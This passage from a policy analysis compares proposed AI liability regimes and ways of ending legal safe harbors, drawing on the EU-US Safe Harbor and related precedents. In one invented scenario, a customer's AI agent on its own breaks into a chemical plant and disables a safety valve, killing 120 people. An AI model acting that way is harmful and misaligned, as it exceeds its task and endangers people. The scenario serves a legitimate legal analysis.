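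The assessor, however, would be almost completely immune. Victims could sue it only for death or serious physical injury, not property damage, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. As a matter of law, an assessor that followed the rules could not have committed willful misconduct.

The argument for this immunity is that assessors might refuse the work without it. If an assessor earned $5 million a year from a developer and faced a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of owing $10 billion, its expected liability would be $10 million a year, twice its fee. But near-total immunity goes further than this argument requires. Congress could instead cap a careless assessor's liability at several years of fees, which would give assessors a financial reason to be careful while keeping the work insurable.

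The bill would probably also have ended SB 3444's liability shield. It requires safety frameworks and transparency reports, which overlap with the shield's conditions, so if both bills had become law, developers would have had to publish plans without getting protection in return.

### Liability without fault

Supporters of strict liability want developers to pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would apply it to developing and releasing frontier models.

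The model bill applies once a developer's models cause 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months, so a developer could reach a threshold even if each of its models caused only a few deaths. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, for instance because one modified another's, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Businesses that only use the model would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws could still apply to them. The bill would also void contracts that make these businesses cover the developer's liability.

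The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that the most powerful AI companies won't reliably take care, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. The second argument is stronger, because even a court willing to punish carelessness would need to know which tests a developer ran and what its engineers concluded.

Strict liability might also make developers more willing to admit mistakes. Under a negligence rule, an engineer's statement that she skipped a test can decide the case. Under strict liability, the developer owes the same compensation whether or not she skipped it, so its lawyers have less reason to keep the statement out of an incident report. They would still worry about evidence that the model caused the harm, and about punitive damages.

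The main objection to strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm a model does but collects only part of the benefit. If a model would save hospitals $5 billion and earn its developer $300 million, an expected liability of $400 million would keep it off the market even though society would gain from it. Strict liability also deters less once the damage exceeds what the developer owns. A company worth $20 billion loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $60 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional harm. Mandatory insurance would help, but the model bill does not include it.

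Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a federal proposal on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service describes the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, which is an earlier stage than a bill. It would make it easier for third parties to sue over harm caused by developers' agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

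A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The liability would be criminal as well as civil, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

The Trump administration also says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". A shield like the one in SB 3444 would undermine that policy. But Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning that, under current law, nobody might be liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. If Weil is right, relying on existing liability leaves a gap even without a shield.

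### One catastrophe under each design

Suppose a developer, Rowan, spends $300 million on computing to train a model. It publishes a safety plan under which its engineers will test whether the model can attack industrial control systems and will review the results before release. Rowan runs the tests on schedule, but the engineer in charge reads only a summary and misses two successful attacks. Rowan then publishes a report that mentions no serious risk, and it releases the model.

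Four months later, a customer's agent running on the model breaks into a chemical plant on its own and disables a safety valve. The explosion kills 120 people and causes $2 billion in losses. A court would call the engineer's review careless but not reckless.

| Design | Who bears the $2 billion | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Rowan, if the victims can prove that its carelessness caused the explosion | Rowan failed to take reasonable care |
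| SB 3444 | The victims and their insurers, unless they can recover from the customer or the plant | Rowan published its documents, followed its plan and was not reckless |
| RISE Act | Same as ordinary law | No professional was using the model for a client |
| Texas AI statute | Same as ordinary law | Its defenses apply only when the attorney general enforces the act |
| SB 813 | Depends on how strongly certification protects Rowan | The certifying body may have missed the attacks too |
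| FRONTIER Act | Rowan, as under ordinary law; not its assessor | An assessment protects only the assessor |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Rowan | The victims need not prove carelessness |
| CLAIM Act draft | Rowan | Reasonable care is no defense |

Under SB 3444, the victims' best argument would be that a careless review does not count as following the plan. If Rowan had promised that engineers would "examine every test result", the victims would probably win, because the engineer examined only a summary. If it had made the vaguer promise that they would "consider the results", Rowan would probably win and avoid paying up to $2 billion.

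The effect of SB 813 would depend largely on the legal form of its protection. If certification were an affirmative defense, Rowan could show its certificate and owe nothing, even though it had been careless. If certification created only a rebuttable presumption that Rowan had taken reasonable care, the victims could overcome it with the test records, which they would first have to get from Rowan.

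The RISE Act would matter if a licensed engineer had used Rowan's model to check the plant's valves for a client and the model had wrongly approved a faulty one. Rowan would be immune if it had published the required documents, and the victims would have to sue the engineer. But if Rowan had discovered on May 1 that its model made this mistake, it would have had until May 31 to update the documents. If it missed that deadline, it would still be immune for an explosion on May 20 but could be liable for one on June 10 that the update would have prevented.

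### Publication, conduct or outside verification

Publication is the easiest condition to check because a web page is dated and public. It also lets outsiders compare a developer's promises with what it did. But a developer that writes its own plan can choose how much to promise. A developer that promises 40 named tests and skips one has broken its plan, while a rival that promises "appropriate testing" can skip the same test and keep its shield. Lawyers for both would recommend the vaguer plan, and safety plans could come to resemble the boilerplate warnings that companies attach to their forecasts.

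A legislature can reduce this problem by specifying what a plan must contain. But it can then simply require the plan, as California and Illinois do. Granting immunity to developers whose models cause catastrophes is a very large concession when states can require the plan without it.

Conditioning the shield on a developer's conduct targets something more important than whether it published a plan, but the standard of conduct is hard to set at a useful level. A shield that requires reasonable care adds little to ordinary negligence law, as with Ohio's data-breach defense. One that requires only that the developer avoided recklessness, as under SB 3444, protects careless developers and leaves their victims to bear the losses. Under either standard, developers would have little certainty before a trial that the shield covers them.

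The AI LEAD Act, another federal proposal, treats compliance as evidence rather than as a shield. A product that violates an applicable safety rule counts as defective for the risks that the rule addresses, but a product that complies can still be found defective. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which defense lawyers write, calls this provision biased. The provision is certainly one-sided, but there is a good reason for this, because breaking a minimum rule is strong evidence that something was wrong, while meeting it shows only that the developer met the minimum.

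Outside verification could catch mistakes before release, which a lawsuit cannot do. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse", because society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models. One possible reason is that investigating a danger creates evidence that victims can use later. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. In the invented case, a competent assessor with access to the test records might have found both attacks.

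Even without bribery, an assessor may become too friendly to the developer that pays it, a problem known as capture. If three assessors compete for five large developers, each knows it could lose a fifth of the market by writing a harsh report. Certification bodies under SB 813 would have faced this pressure, and they would also have set the standards they applied.

The FRONTIER Act has several protections against capture. Assessors must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. An assessor can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the assessors were really independent. But the developer would still choose its assessor. The department could assign assessors to developers and rotate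 them every few years, so that assessors could no longer win repeat business by being lenient.

Capture would be more dangerous if passing an assessment also reduced liability. Suppose Rowan faces a 2% chance of owing $2 billion. A certificate that removed this liability would be worth $40 million to Rowan, giving it a strong reason to look for an easy assessor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a favorable report would be worth much less because victims could still sue. Those lawsuits also provide a check on assessors, since evidence that comes out in court could show the department that a report was wrong. Until assessors have a record of finding serious problems, it is safer to keep their approval separate from developers' liability.

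### How thresholds go stale

Most of these proposals identify frontier developers by the computing power or cost of training their models. A developer can measure both before training, so it knows in advance whether it is covered, but neither measures danger. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and each operation gets cheaper as hardware improves. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large one's abilities.

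The next table shows how quickly SB 3444's definition could have become outdated. The figures are invented, on the assumption that each year the number of operations needed to train a model with a given set of dangerous abilities halves and the price of an operation falls by a quarter.

| Year of training | Operations needed | Computing cost | Frontier model under SB 3444? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Yes, on both tests |
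| 2027 | 2 × 10²⁶ | $75 million | Yes, on operations only |
| 2028 | 1 × 10²⁶ | $28 million | No, because it must exceed 10²⁶ |

The model is equally dangerous in all three years. Once it drops below the threshold, the 2028 developer would have no shield under SB 3444 and would face ordinary liability. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have no duties for that model. Developers therefore have a reason to stay just below a threshold that imposes duties and to go just above one that grants a shield. A developer whose training run would cost $95 million could qualify for SB 3444's protection by spending another $6 million on computing it did not need.

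Thresholds can also become too broad. If in a few years ordinary companies routinely train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a shield meant for a handful of developers would cover hundreds.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill requires a developer to pass a computing threshold, which each state can adjust, and also to have a model capable of causing catastrophic harm. The second test tracks danger better than the first, but it is harder to tell whether a developer meets it, because the clearest proof that a model can cause a catastrophe is that it has caused one. Since a developer must meet both tests, the bill leaves out a dangerous model if its developer has never passed the computing threshold.

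Revenue is an even weaker measure of danger. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed assessor only for developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that spent $20 billion on a very capable model but earned only $4 billion would not need one, even if it used the model internally.

The act requires the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years and to account for gains in training efficiency. Such gains usually mean that a threshold should fall, since dangerous models need less computing than before. But the department may only raise thresholds, and lowering one would require a new law. Congress could instead let the department move thresholds in either direction. The act already requires at least 180 days' notice before any change takes effect, which should ease any concern developers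 have that a lower threshold could begin to apply to them in the middle of a training run.

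## Ways of ending a safe harbor and protecting those who relied on it

Lawmakers can amend an outdated threshold, but sometimes they will want to end the whole safe harbor. How they end it affects people who have already relied on it and how many developers will trust the next one.

### Five endings

| Ending | Who decides | Notice | Conduct while the protection was in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The legislature, which sets the date in advance | Years, though late renewals can leave people guessing | Protected if the statute provides for it, as the 2015 sharing act does |
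| Periodic renewal | An agency or official, at fixed intervals and after taking evidence | Usually months, because the review follows a timetable | Normally stays protected |
| Agency rescission | The agency that made the promise | None for most guidance; a public comment period for a binding rule | Depends largely on the agency if the promise was only guidance |
| Annulment | A court, when someone brings a case | None after the ruling, unless the court delays its effect | Uncertain, because the court may hold that the protection was never valid |
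| Removal of one participant or certifier | The supervising agency, or the participant by leaving | Often a warning to the certifier but little to its clients | Depends on the program's rules |

A sunset and a periodic renewal both force a decision by a known date. But a legislature can tie its decision to unrelated disputes, as Congress did before the lapses in the cyber-sharing law, while an official who renews copyright exemptions has to follow a published schedule and consider evidence. Rescission can be the fastest way for an agency to end a safe harbor. The Justice Department withdrew its antitrust safety zones in 2023, one day after announcing that it would.

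### The EU–US Safe Harbor

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In July 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepted that American companies gave adequate protection if they joined a program called Safe Harbor. Members had to state in their public privacy policies that they followed a set of privacy principles, and certify this to the US Department of Commerce every year. European firms could send members payroll records or customer lists without a separate legal basis for the transfer. Membership grew from 400 companies in 2004 to 3,246 in 2013, according to the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013).

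The Department of Commerce checked that each certification was complete, but companies vouched for their own compliance. *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), an audit by the consulting firm Galexia, found that only 348 of the 1,597 entries on the department's list met even basic requirements. Galexia first removed 26 duplicate or irrelevant entries and 462 whose certification had lapsed. Among the remaining 1,109, it found 127 privacy policies that did not mention Safe Harbor and 279 that did not identify who would handle complaints. Another 107 companies had chosen arbitrators that ordinary people could not afford.

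The usual pass rate of 22% (348 of 1,597) therefore counts lapsed members as failures. Among entries with a current certification, 31% passed. But Galexia tested only the enforcement principle, one of seven, so fewer companies may have complied with all seven.

Some companies falsely claimed to be members. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told the European Parliament that Galexia had found 208 false claims in 2008, 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013. Anyone could detect these claims by checking the public list, but the companies faced little risk of punishment. According to Connolly, the FTC, which enforced the promises, took action against six small companies in 2009 and imposed no real sanctions. It eventually brought 39 cases under the program, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges*. In 2019, more than three years after the EU program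 ended, the FTC was still sending warning letters to 13 companies that falsely claimed to belong to Safe Harbor or its Swiss counterpart.

The program ended for a different reason, American surveillance. After leaks about that surveillance, Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's data transfers. On October 6, 2015, the EU's highest court annulled the Commission's decision because of US surveillance law and the lack of remedies for Europeans in American courts. According to Kerry and Long's *The Impact of the Court of Justice of the EU’s Judgment*, about 4,400 companies relied on Safe Harbor at the time. Companies that had followed every principle lost their protection on the same day as those that had lied. The Commission could have suspended or revoked the program itself and given companies time to prepare.

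Ten days after the ruling, the Article 29 Working Party (2015), a body of European data protection regulators, said that transfers still relying on Safe Harbor were unlawful. But it put off coordinated enforcement until at least the end of January 2016, and said companies could still use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that bind the sender and the recipient to protect the data. Companies had no legal immunity during this grace period, because each regulator could still investigate complaints.

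### What companies did after the rulings

Most companies seem to have kept sending data. The DMA, a British trade association for marketers, surveyed its members at the government's request. Its *Find out how the invalidation of Safe Harbour affects business* reports that 43% had not stopped their transfers, while 9% had lost money by halting them. Standard clauses were in use at 30%, but 40% had put no alternative in place. The summary doesn't give the number of respondents, and 28% of respondents had not used Safe Harbor, so some had nothing to replace. Changing the legal basis for transfers was fairly cheap for most companies. Digiday's *What revoking Safe Harbor is costing businesses* reported that it cost 63% of companies less than £10,000, and 18% between £50,000 and £100,000.

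Inspections are better evidence than a survey because companies cannot choose whether to answer. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information inspected 35 international companies based in the city and found that the vast majority had switched to standard clauses within a few months (*Inadmissible data transfer to the USA*, 2016). A few still had no legal basis after six months. The regulator fined Adobe €8,000, the drinks maker Punica €9,000 and Unilever €11,000 (Fortune, 2016). It could have imposed up to €300,000, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but it reduced the fines because all three switched once proceedings began. Companies that switched only after proceedings began therefore paid about as much in fines as many others had spent on switching promptly.

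The EU and the United States replaced Safe Harbor with the Privacy Shield in 2016. Many companies were wary of it at first. IAPP's *Privacy Shield Skepticism and Pending Legal Action Against Standard Contractual Clauses* (2016), a survey of 600 privacy professionals, found that 50% of companies had used Safe Harbor but only 34% planned to use the new program. More than 80% relied on standard contractual clauses. Still, more than 5,000 companies had joined the Privacy Shield by July 2020, when the court annulled it too.

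This time regulators offered no grace period, reasoning that the court had not kept the Privacy Shield in effect temporarily, according to SCL's *EDPB FAQs clarify the impact of the decision in Schrems II* (2020). Companies still planned much the same response as before. Fieldfisher's *The results are in* (2020), a law firm's survey with 138 responses, found that about 58% planned to ask their American suppliers to move to standard clauses, and around a third preferred to wait for guidance. Only 12% intended to reduce their use of data processors outside Europe, and 5% intended to stop using them. The firm recruited respondents through its blog and LinkedIn, and asked only about intentions. Schrems also surveyed technology companies and called their compliance "shockingly poor", according to Insurance Journal's *Major U.S. Tech Firms Look to Be Ignoring Europe’s Data Privacy Rules* (2020).

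A third program, the Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and an appeal is pending. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove an FTC commissioner without cause, which undermined the agency's claim to be an independent privacy regulator. Schrems's organization, noyb, then asked the Commission for an "orderly" withdrawal (noyb, *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). European regulators asked for a review. Officials on both sides said in November that the framework remained sound, and it had more than 3,700 participants (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

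When two safe harbors ended suddenly, companies coped largely because they could use standard clauses instead. If a safe harbor for AI incident reports ended, developers would have no similar substitute to protect the reports they had already filed.

### Removing one certifier

An agency can also end protection for one group of companies while leaving the safe harbor open to others. American law requires websites for children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's data. The FTC approves private organizations to certify websites, and it treats the websites they certify as complying with these requirements.

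The FTC approved one such organization, Aristotle, in 2012. Early in 2021 it warned Aristotle that its monitoring of members might be insufficient. After Aristotle replied inadequately, FTC staff told it that they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, and on August 4 the FTC announced its removal from the list, the first in the program's two decades, according to Millar and Marshall (2021). The FTC said that websites that had paid Aristotle could no longer receive favorable treatment, and it pointed to the conflict of interest that arises when certifiers depend on fees from the companies they oversee.

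The removal gave the six other approved organizations a reason to check their members more carefully. But it treated all of Aristotle's members the same, including any that had followed the rule and could not have known that Aristotle was neglecting others. The announcement gave them no time to find another certifier and did not address their conduct while certified. An AI law that relied on private certifiers could give each client 90 days to find a new one and preserve the client's protection for the time it was certified, unless it had misled the old certifier.

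### What agencies owe people who relied on them

American courts let agencies change their policies but require them to explain why. The Supreme Court set out the basic test in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that they could be indecent. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency must explain more if the change contradicts its earlier factual findings or upsets "serious reliance interests". When the case returned in 2012, the Court set aside the commission's orders because the broadcasters had not had fair notice of the stricter policy when they aired the programs.

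In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a new Labor Department regulation because the department had given almost no reasons for changing its position. For decades the department had accepted that car dealers did not owe overtime pay to service advisors, the employees who discuss repairs with customers. It reversed this position in 2011. Dealers had negotiated pay on the old understanding and could owe back pay under the new one.

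In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Court considered a program that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work. The Department of Homeland Security argued that nobody could rely on the program because the original memo conferred no rights. The Court held that the department still had to ask whether people had relied on it, how strongly, and whether other interests outweighed that reliance. The department also had to consider keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it. It could also have considered a longer wind-down.

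An agency ending an AI safe harbor would do well to record who had filed reports under it, what they stood to lose, and why a narrower change or a longer transition would not be enough. But a developer that won a challenge on these grounds would usually get only a new decision, in which the agency could reach the same result with a better explanation.

A non-binding enforcement policy protects developers even less. An agency can usually withdraw one without public comment, and courts often refuse to review a decision about whom to prosecute. The Court agreed to review the program in *Regents* partly because it also gave people benefits such as permission to work. Private plaintiffs and states can ignore the policy even while it is in effect. By contrast, only Congress can repeal a statute, and courts presume that a repeal does not reach past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

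Congress can also protect people who relied on an agency's promise after the agency withdraws it. Under a 1947 law, an employer that relied in good faith on certain written Labor Department rulings has a defense against wage claims, even if the department later rescinds the ruling or a court finds it invalid. A regulation bars the FAA from using pilots' reports in enforcement, but the agency's waiver of penalties rests on an advisory circular, which is easier to change.

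### The case against compensation

Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that governments should generally not compensate people for losses from legal change. Businesses already bear the risk that customers or technology will change, and this makes them careful about what they build. If the government covers losses from new laws, businesses will invest as if the law could never change.

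Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a laboratory for a test that a safe harbor requires. The laboratory would earn $13 million if the requirement lasted and $4 million if it ended, and there is a 40% chance that it will end. The laboratory's expected earnings are $9.4 million, so the company should not build it. If the government promised to make up the difference if the requirement ended, the company would build it anyway and taxpayers would bear the loss. The same reasoning counts against letting companies keep using an outdated test because they have already paid for it.

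Kaplow's argument works less well for disclosure, because there the government wants people to act on its promise. Legal risk makes the laboratory's owner usefully cautious, but it can also deprive the government of a firm's report. In the earlier example of a $50 million penalty, the report is shielded and silence carries a small penalty, so the firm's expected cost is $5 million if it reports and $6 million if it doesn't. If officials later withdraw the protection from reports already filed, the cost of reporting rises to $20 million. The firm will stay silent if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is more than 1 in 15.

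Permanent protection also disadvantages victims, who can never use the report as evidence. The disadvantage is modest if they can still prove their case with other evidence. It would be much larger under a safe harbor that cancelled liability for the harm itself, which is another reason to protect only the act of reporting.

### A retirement timetable

Suppose Congress enacts a reporting law like Moran's bill, with a seven-day deadline and protection only for the report itself. Unlike the bill, this law also sets out how the protection ends:

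| Date | What happens | How a developer might exploit it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2030 | A review begins because auditors found, for the second year running, that developers had not reported over a quarter of serious incidents | Label serious incidents as minor to prevent a review | Auditors choose which logs to inspect and classify the incidents themselves |
| September 2, 2030 | After public comment, the agency gives 180 days' notice that the protection will end | File vague reports about anything that might surface later | A report protects only the facts it contains |
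| March 1, 2031 | The protection closes to incidents discovered from this date on | Backdate a discovery | Developers keep time-stamped records and lose protection for a false date |
| March 7, 2031 | Last protected reports, for incidents discovered on February 28 | Split one incident into several reports to gain time | The deadline runs from the first discovery |
| September 1, 2031 | Last protected updates to earlier reports | Slip a new incident into an update | Updates cover only the original incident |
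| No end date | Reports already filed stay out of evidence | Claim that independent evidence came from the report | Courts admit evidence that others obtained independently |

If a developer discovers an incident on January 20, 2031 and reports it on January 26, a customer who sues in 2033 cannot use the report but can use its own server logs. If the developer discovers another incident on March 5, it must still report it by March 12, but that report has no protection.

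The 180-day notice period will probably produce a rush of reports. This is mostly welcome, since developers may search their logs for incidents they had missed. The agency should keep its penalties for late reports during this period. Waiving them might attract even more reports, but developers would then learn to hold back reports whenever they expected a safe harbor to end.

Developers might also withhold reports if they expected more lenient terms later. Suppose Congress is considering a replacement that would take effect on March 1 and reduce the penalty for the incident itself. A developer that discovers an incident on February 20 has to report it by February 27, but it could gain by waiting a few days and claiming a later discovery. Congress could remove most of this incentive by applying the replacement's terms to incidents that developers discovered shortly before it took effect.

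The greatest danger in ending a safe harbor is that, once it closes, a firm that is unlikely to be found out will again gain by staying silent. The agency should therefore have effective auditors in place before it ends the protection. Otherwise, the underreporting that triggered the review might get worse, and amending the safe harbor might be better than ending it.

In an emergency, the agency could end the protection for new incidents within days. Developers would have less time to change their procedures, but those that had already reported would keep their protection. A court ruling could also end the protection without notice, as one did in Europe. Congress could prepare by adding a separate clause, like the one in the 1947 wage law, that protects reports filed in good faith before the ruling. If a court struck down the whole statute, it might strike down the clause too, so Congress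 should state that it intends the clause to survive on its own.
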